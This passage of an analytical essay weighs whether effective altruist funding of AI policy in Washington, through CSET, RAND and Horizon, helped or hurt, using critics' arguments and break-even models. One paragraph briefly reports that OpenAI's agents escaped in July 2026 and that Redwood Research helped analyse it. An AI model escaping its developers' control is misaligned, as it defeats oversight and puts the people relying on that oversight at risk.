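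The new wealth of Anthropic's employees and founders could not have paid for policy staff in 2019. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and that the founders may have to wait until November. If AI policy groups in Washington had relied on these donors, they would have received their first large grants about eight years after CSET opened and five years after ChatGPT's release. The new wealth is therefore a poor reason to think the early grants were unnecessary, but a better reason to think that another grant of the same size would change little now, because somebody else may soon be willing to make it.

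The new donors are not wholly independent of the old one. Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the money, alongside the OpenAI Foundation. Berger said in July that he did not expect Coefficient to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". If Coefficient advises many of these donors, its staff will still choose much of what gets funded, with money from more people.

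A think tank that lives on gifts of Anthropic shares can lose its budget if a rule it recommends hurts the company, a problem that grants from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune mostly didn't create. TNW argues that if AI shares fall, the whole field will have less money for checking AI companies just when people have more reason to check them. Some funders have tried to protect themselves. Coefficient announced in October 2026 that it and Good Ventures would by default keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in, and would donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. The Astralis Foundation, which expects to give about $100 million in 2026, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

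### Why a few large channels attract opposition

The new money could also strengthen opposition to AI safety groups. In *The Flood*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that Washington has only a handful of advocacy groups able to take large donations for AI safety, so new donors will give to the same few. Opponents can then describe "AI safety" as one cluster of organisations with one set of donors, raise money against it and counter its spending at a fraction of the cost. He thinks a tight cluster of funders in the style of effective altruism makes this especially easy.

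Leicht's main evidence is the 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th district. Public First backed Alex Bores, a champion of AI safety, and the industry group Leading the Future spent heavily to stop him. After about $19 million in spending, Micah Lasher, the favourite from the start, won. Leicht believes that such fights scare other candidates away from AI altogether. But one race won by the favourite is weak evidence for a general rule, and pro-safety groups did well in November. The race also involved campaign spending, whereas a fellowship or a translation of a Chinese procurement notice gives opponents less to attack in advertisements.

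Leicht's other example is a bill drafted by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. It would have applied the strictest state rules on frontier AI nationwide and strengthened CAISI, in exchange for overriding many state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht accepts that the group had reasons to hold out for a better deal, but he thinks the bill deserved backing from at least one well-funded safety group. With so few groups, a legislator who wanted to try a different compromise had no group to turn to for support.

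Defenders of a concentrated effort reply that no AI law will pass without Democrats, and that Democrats won't support one that labour unions and child safety groups oppose. They argue that splitting the money would only weaken the one coalition that can win. Leicht answers that extra money does little once a group has made its case to a few legislators and a presidential candidate. After that, he would rather fund a second group that can talk to politicians the first cannot reach. The groups' poor contacts among Republicans in 2025 favour Leicht, because they suggest the coalition lacks reach more than strength.

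Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, similarly wrote in 2025 that money from different donors is less interchangeable in policy than in other causes, because a group's donors affect who will listen to it. Many of its best grantees wanted less than half of their income to come from any one source. For such a group, a dollar from another donor can allow Good Ventures to give another dollar that it would otherwise have had to withhold.

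This makes it harder to divide credit among donors, since each can truthfully claim that the second dollar depended on it. It also means that a rival funder in 2019 might have contributed more than the money it gave. With two equal donors, CSET could have hired the same analysts, and Bordelon could not have written that its money came almost entirely from one donor.

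## How insiders and critics judge the balance

CSET took the most effective altruist money of any grantee and has had the least visible trouble over it. It received more than RAND, Horizon and the Foundation for American Innovation combined, yet Republican-led committees kept inviting its staff to testify. RAND received less than half as much as CSET and drew two critical letters from members of Congress.

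| Case | Effective altruist money | What it probably added | Harm that may come from the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | About $105 million | The institution, its data and an early start | None visible by April 2026 |
| RAND | $42 million or $46 million | Research and staff time on AI, but little of RAND's access | A possible minor part in Congress's complaints |
| Horizon | At least $12 million | Some extra specialists in government | Hostile press, but no publicly recorded refusal |
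| Foundation for American Innovation | About $1 million | A little conservative work on AI safety | None on record |
| CAISI | None | Nothing directly | A possible small part in the removal of one director |

The difference between CSET and RAND probably has more to do with how close each one's work was to a binding rule. RAND staff gave the White House text for an executive order, while CSET mostly supplied research on China, which both parties wanted. Horizon's fellows worked closer to legislation than either, but the host offices had chosen and supervised them, so each had its own reasons to defend the arrangement. Five cases can't prove this. CSET also had Georgetown's name and many intelligence veterans on staff, and nobody can say how it would have fared without them.

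CAISI took no grant, and nobody has suggested that Collin Burns owed his career to one. If the label helped end his job there, the harm fell on someone outside the grant programme. A funder that reviews its grants one at a time would miss that harm, so it could judge every grant correctly and still misjudge the programme's overall effect.

### The case that the money paid off

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, thinks the early bets on AI "have aged really well and look quite prescient". Smith, who interviewed him, introduced that remark by describing the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026. One of the two main outside groups OpenAI brought in to analyse the escape was Redwood Research, which Coefficient had helped to start and had given $36 million the previous November. Berger argues that government moves too slowly to build such a group in advance, and that companies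 shouldn't regulate themselves. He accepts that "being weird is a cost", but thinks philanthropy should back ideas with a strong ethical argument but no majority support and no market.

Berger's forecast and his grants should be judged separately, because the agents could have escaped as his colleagues feared even if no grant had made anyone safer. Redwood's role is better evidence for the grants, since OpenAI had a real emergency and wanted Redwood's help. But Redwood does technical work and its client was a company, so the episode is little evidence of whether a fellow in a Senate office or a think tank's report on chips was worth the money.

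Some of the movement's supporters go much further than Berger. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher, told AFP at a conference in New York that "without those pioneers" nobody would take the danger from AI seriously even now, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). That is hard to believe. Pentagon officials were working on AI before the movement's money arrived in Washington. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or a similar disaster. Some of them may have picked up the worry from people the movement funded, but probably not all of them did.

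Luke Muehlhauser's defence was that most concrete progress on the worst risks had come from "dozens of people toiling away mostly behind-the-scenes for years". His examples, which he qualified with "arguably", were the network of government safety institutes, the draft code of practice for Europe's AI law, companies' own safety policies, the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and some technical research. He was answering people who wanted louder public warnings. He wanted those warnings too, but thought they would have limited effect while AI had automated little of the economy and its failures had killed few people.

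If he is right, the label should do less damage than one would think from the headlines, because an official drafting a rule on chipmaking machines needs the technical details to be correct and may not care who paid for them. But only two of his examples, the American safety institute and the export controls, are from Washington. In both cases, it is easier to show that people with ties to the money were present than that they changed the result.

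Muehlhauser also thought that the greatest barrier to reducing the risk was a lack of political will. Quiet expertise does not create political will, and a label that opponents can attack reduces it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian objected to the secrecy of the same quiet methods that Muehlhauser credits with the progress. Working out of view probably helped grantees get technical details into policy, but it also meant that few people outside the network had any reason to defend it when journalists described it.

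### Insiders who are less satisfied

Akash, a commenter on AI policy who joined Habryka's argument with Open Philanthropy, complained that the funder avoided people who might say something controversial and still had a poor reputation among many journalists and policy people. Akash called this a "lose-lose". Akash had no objection to a funder making friends and avoiding offence, and would have been more forgiving if the caution had produced influence to match the money.

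Akash blames the poor reputation partly on propaganda against anyone who worries about AI, and partly on the funder. Akash says impartial observers could reasonably find the funder evasive, too tied to AI companies, and too unwilling to admit how much one billionaire's preferences limited its grants. Akash also says the funder tried to stop or restrain several attempts to explain the risks bluntly to policymakers because it considered the messengers too inexperienced.

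This suggests that grantees held back some arguments, a loss that a count of cancelled meetings would leave out and the hardest one to verify. Akash acknowledges that the funder had to choose between people who understood the technical risks but often had no policy experience and people with policy experience who were often new to the subject. The money did not always make people timid. Bordelon reported that the Center for AI Safety received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy only months before it organised its 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, though Akash doubts that someone deep in the funder's circle would have produced that statement.

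Akash does credit Open Philanthropy with building the field early, raising awareness at universities and starting the careers of some policy leaders, especially in Britain. Akash also concedes that its gatekeeping may have prevented some harm.

Habryka's verdict is harsher. He has "huge respect" for many people at the funder, but he thinks that an organisation can get many things right and still do more harm than good overall, because a few mistakes can "flip the sign". The arithmetic is simple enough. Suppose that nineteen grants do 5 units of good each, and a twentieth does 120 units of harm:

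19 × 5 − 120 = −25 units.

A single very good or very bad grant can outweigh nineteen others, so a funder with a 95 per cent success rate could still do more harm than good. Habryka's principle can't show whether the overall effect was good or bad unless somebody identifies the large mistake and estimates how much harm it did.

The public record contains two candidates for an error on the scale Habryka has in mind. One is the reluctance to fund conservative groups, because of which the field may have lost contacts and time. That loss would outweigh everything CSET and Horizon added only if the missing contacts had changed a major decision, and no such decision has come to light. The other is the $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017. If it helped speed up a dangerous race, it could be an error of that size, but it would then count against the funder as a whole and not its policy work in Washington.

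Habryka also said that people around the funder felt less free to speak or to take up unpopular causes. Moskovitz accepted this account of how they felt, said he had not intended it, and promised to reduce the effect if he could.

### Opponents who agree that the field was empty

Opponents of AI regulation credit Open Philanthropy with more influence than most of its supporters claim. During the 2024 debate over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, some opponents argued that when ChatGPT appeared, nearly all the groups working on AI policy were run by "doomers" and funded by effective altruists. They said universities and companies had seen little reason to talk to legislators, so legislators listened to these groups because "they were the only ones who showed up", and early policy adopted the groups' assumptions. They cite the computing threshold in Biden's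 executive order as one example.

These critics also compare Washington with California. From the autumn of 2023, Chuck Schumer's Senate forums brought in more than 150 people, including academics, investors, teachers and civil rights leaders, and the critics say the debate in Washington then grew calmer. California held no similar forums, and they say the bill's author there, Scott Wiener, relied on the Center for AI Safety, which had by then received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy.

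On this account, most of the early capacity would not have existed without the money. Opponents accept this but deny that the capacity was worth having. The best reply is that the people who stayed away were to blame for the empty field, and that without the grantees, legislators would have heard mostly from companies. The opponents' own version of events also suggests that the harm was short-lived. If one set of forums was enough to correct it, the grantees dominated the debate in Washington for about a year. However, comparing only Congress and California cannot show that the forums made the difference, because the two differ in many other ways.

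The California case suggests that the label can help as well as harm. Wiener had worked with effective altruists on housing for years before the bill. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, lists the movement as the first big funder of the campaign to build more homes. The opponents call this relationship undue influence, but it also gave at least one powerful legislator good reason to take calls from the movement.

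In a newer line of attack, Shyam Sankar, an executive at the defence software company Palantir, treats the money itself as the harm, regardless of what the grantees got right or wrong. Effective altruism's "ideas and money course through institutions" that build and govern AI, he argues, and he compares its members to Lenin's revolutionary vanguard (Sankar (2026), in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*). If he is right, every grant counts against the movement. But fellows in Senate offices couldn't force anyone to comply, as a vanguard does, because the offices could send them home at any time. Olvera, who came to the movement as an American diplomat, says that many of its members, even in AI safety, don't believe that AI will kill everyone, and that the movement is "being judged by its loudest minority".

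### Whether the expertise displaced something better

Deborah Raji objects that Washington acquired the wrong expertise. She told Bordelon that the focus on extinction was "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". She expected it to steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy, and towards policies that were "fundamentally inappropriate". Venkatasubramanian said Congress has so little patience for technology that "we get one shot" before it stops paying attention. If so, hearings on engineered viruses take time away from issues such as biased hiring software.

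Critics outside Washington have made the same point about money. AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies automated decisions, contrasts present needs with the $336 million that Open Philanthropy has directed to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (2026), Faine Greenwood, who writes about drones, compares AI regulation with drone regulation. American regulators made drone rules by paying engineers and safety experts to study collisions with passenger jets. Greenwood asks readers to imagine that the regulators had instead paid recent graduates and bloggers to study superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones at people.

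RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, answered the displacement argument in 2023 by saying that analysts "can, and should" study catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. Some later events support him. Biden's order covered discrimination, privacy and jobs as well as frontier models. Congress also kept working on AI after its first attempt, and members were still drafting bills in 2026. Greenwood's comparison persuades only readers who already find the danger absurd, and it does not fit CSET, which hired experienced officials.

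But neither reply rules out displacement. In late September 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen and other groups held a briefing on AI and civil rights, which Senator Cory Booker attended. Raji thought their alliance was far weaker than Open Philanthropy's network, which she called better coordinated and "so homogenous in their ideology". A busy aide who spends an hour on one subject has an hour less for others. Nobody seems to have compared committee calendars or staff time to find out how often that happened.

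### Too close to the companies

Many of the newest critics share the movement's fear of AI. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement is too entangled with the industry, and too willing to let AI inherit the future, to lead the resistance. He wants "humanists" to lead it instead. The movement and the industry have many close ties. Holden Karnofsky, once Open Philanthropy's chief executive, now works at Anthropic. He is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, and used to share a home with her brother Dario, who runs the company. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had led Open Philanthropy's research into how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be, left in October 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models (Carlsmith, 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*).

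Friendship does not prove deference, and there is some evidence of independence. In 2023 Jeff Alstott at RAND proposed licensing, which Anthropic's Jack Clark opposed. When people doubted that Open Philanthropy's grantees would dare criticise AI companies, Muehlhauser posted a list of grantees and staff who had. Readers soon found that it wrongly included two journalists whose publication the funder had never supported. Asked whether Coefficient was in effect the "Anthropic Foundation", Berger said it was "definitely not".

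Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 led to an open break with some AI safety advocates. *The MisAnthropic Statement* calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of weakening its safety pledges while using safety as a brand. Its signatories include Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety group. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that they signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, better known as Beff Jezos, who campaigns for faster AI development. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes a bitter split between the company and the movement that helped create it.

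That is good evidence that fear of AI doesn't make people loyal to Anthropic, but weaker evidence about Washington grantees, since neither Soares nor Tegmark runs an institution that Open Philanthropy built there. Williams's claim would be easier to judge if someone compared what grantees and similar groups funded by other donors said about rules that would cost Anthropic money.

Conservative reporters use some of the same ties to make a nearly opposite charge. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) suspects that these groups serve Anthropic by raising the alarm about AI, while Williams fears that the movement serves the companies by going easy on them. Alexander answers the first suspicion fairly well by noting that unaffiliated researchers are about as worried as company staff, and that many company leaders gave the same warnings before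 they had companies to promote. But this doesn't answer Williams, who thinks that the danger is real and that the movement won't confront the people causing it.

*Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), an article in the left-wing magazine Jacobin, dismisses much of the capacity as jobs for the movement's members. It counts nearly $490 million of Coefficient's roughly $840 million in 2025 grants as spending on long-term and existential risk, compared with about $150 million for global health. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that global health had received much more than AI for many years. Both claims can be true because Robinson's covers the whole movement over a long period, while Jacobin's covers one funder in one year.

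Jacobin also argues that a field that includes Anthropic, a company worth $1.5 trillion, can't be short of money. But Anthropic's shareholders don't pay for congressional fellows, and the company's valuation doesn't measure how many independent people are checking its claims. The complaint about jobs is fairer when applied to conferences and retreats than to CSET, where most of the founding staff came from government.

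### A break-even model

None of these people has put a number on the balance. A simple illustrative model helps to show what they would need to disagree about, but nobody has measured the quantities in it.

Let *a* be the attributable share. Let *d* be the fraction by which the label weakens all the field's work, including work that other donors would have paid for. If the field has 100 units of capacity, it achieves 100 × (1 − *d*) with the money and the label. Without either, it would have had 100 × (1 − *a*). The net gain is therefore

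100 × (1 − *d*) − 100 × (1 − *a*) = 100 × (*a* − *d*),

and the money helped whenever *a* is larger than *d*.

| Attributable share | Label weakens work by 10 per cent | By 30 per cent | By 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | +10 | −10 | −30 |
| 40 per cent | +30 | +10 | −10 |
| 67 per cent | +57 | +37 | +17 |
| 90 per cent | +80 | +60 | +40 |

If the attributable share is two thirds, as in the earlier staff-years example, the label would have to destroy two thirds of the value of everybody's work before the grants did net harm. If the share is 20 per cent, a fairly modest loss of trust would be enough. The verdict therefore depends heavily on what other donors would have funded. Someone who thinks that Schmidt or the Hewlett Foundation would soon have paid for most of the work should worry about a level of damage from the label that Berger could reasonably dismiss.

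### Changing the assumptions

The label doesn't cost the same under every government. Suppose that it weakens the field's work by 5 per cent when a friendly party is in power and by 45 per cent when a hostile one is, and that the attributable share is 40 per cent. The money then gains 35 units in friendly years and loses 5 in hostile ones. It does net harm only if more than seven eighths of the work that matters falls in the hostile years:

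5 + (40 × 7/8) = 40 per cent.

That could happen if the decisive years for AI policy come under a hostile president. Even a friendlier president may not offer much support, because the movement has critics on the left as well as in the current White House, where a memo accused it of preferring "shrimp over families". Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, wrote in the left-leaning New Republic that Silicon Valley's elite had adopted the movement to justify hoarding wealth. Party is also a crude measure of hostility, because Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wanted CAISI to do more research in the same year that Hegseth, also a Republican, used the movement's name as an insult. Forlini reports a fear that the attacks could break up the emerging bipartisan agreement on AI rules, which would widen the gap between friendly and hostile years.

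Much of the label would exist even if Open Philanthropy had never made a grant in Washington. FTX would still have collapsed, and Anthropic would still have quarrelled with the Pentagon. Call this background discount *d*₀. Without the grants, the field would have achieved 100 × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *d*₀), so the money helped when

*a* > (*d* − *d*₀) ÷ (1 − *d*₀).

If the label weakens work by 30 per cent, but would have weakened it by 20 per cent even without the Washington grants, the break-even share of work attributable to the grants falls from 30 per cent to 10 ÷ 80 = 12.5 per cent. However, the label's damage and the attributable share must be measured against the same baseline. Blaming the grants only for the extra 10 per cent assumes that the movement would still exist without them. In that case, Jaan Tallinn might have paid for some of the same work, which lowers the attributable share.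 If the baseline is instead a world without the movement, Tallinn's money counts as a benefit, but the damage from FTX must be counted too.

The benefits of the grants could outlast the damage from the label, because people can drop a label and keep their skills. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a 2025 essay from inside the movement, describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. But opponents remember the movement's past. Good Ventures reportedly stopped its own funding for work on farmed shrimp in 2024, and officials were still bringing up shrimp two years later. Jacobin's November 2026 article opened with a photograph of Caroline Ellison, who used to run Bankman-Fried's trading firm and had recently taken a job at Manifund, a fundraising body in the movement.

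Spending money can also provoke opponents to spend their own, which is part of Leicht's argument for a less concentrated field. If the grants produce a net gain of 20 units and opponents then cancel 30, the result depends on how much of that opposition the grants provoked. If they provoked all of it, the result is a loss of 10. If AI companies would have mounted half of it anyway to protect their profits, only 15 units count against the grants, and the result is a gain of 5. The companies' commercial motives make the second assumption more plausible for the past. It may be less plausible for the future, since Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026) was already attacking the fortunes of AI company staff in August, before most of that money had been spent.

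The model's largest assumption is that the work is good. An opponent of regulation who thinks each unit of capacity does harm would reverse every sign in the table. That person would see a high attributable share as bad and welcome the damage from the label, because it reduces the influence of bad advice. David Sacks and Brandes might agree that the money created most of the field but disagree about whether that was good.

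Raji's position takes one more step, because she doesn't need to think the work worthless. Suppose that the attributable share is 60 per cent and the label cost 20 per cent, for a gain of 40 units, and that each of the 60 added units displaces half a unit of work on present harms. If both kinds of work are equally valuable, the money still comes out ahead:

40 − (60 × 0.5) = +10 units.

If work on present harms is worth twice as much, it doesn't:

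40 − (60 × 0.5 × 2) = −20 units.

If each added unit displaces only a tenth of a unit, the gain is 28 even at Raji's higher valuation. Committee records could help establish the rate of displacement, but not whether a biased hiring system today matters more than a small chance of catastrophe later.
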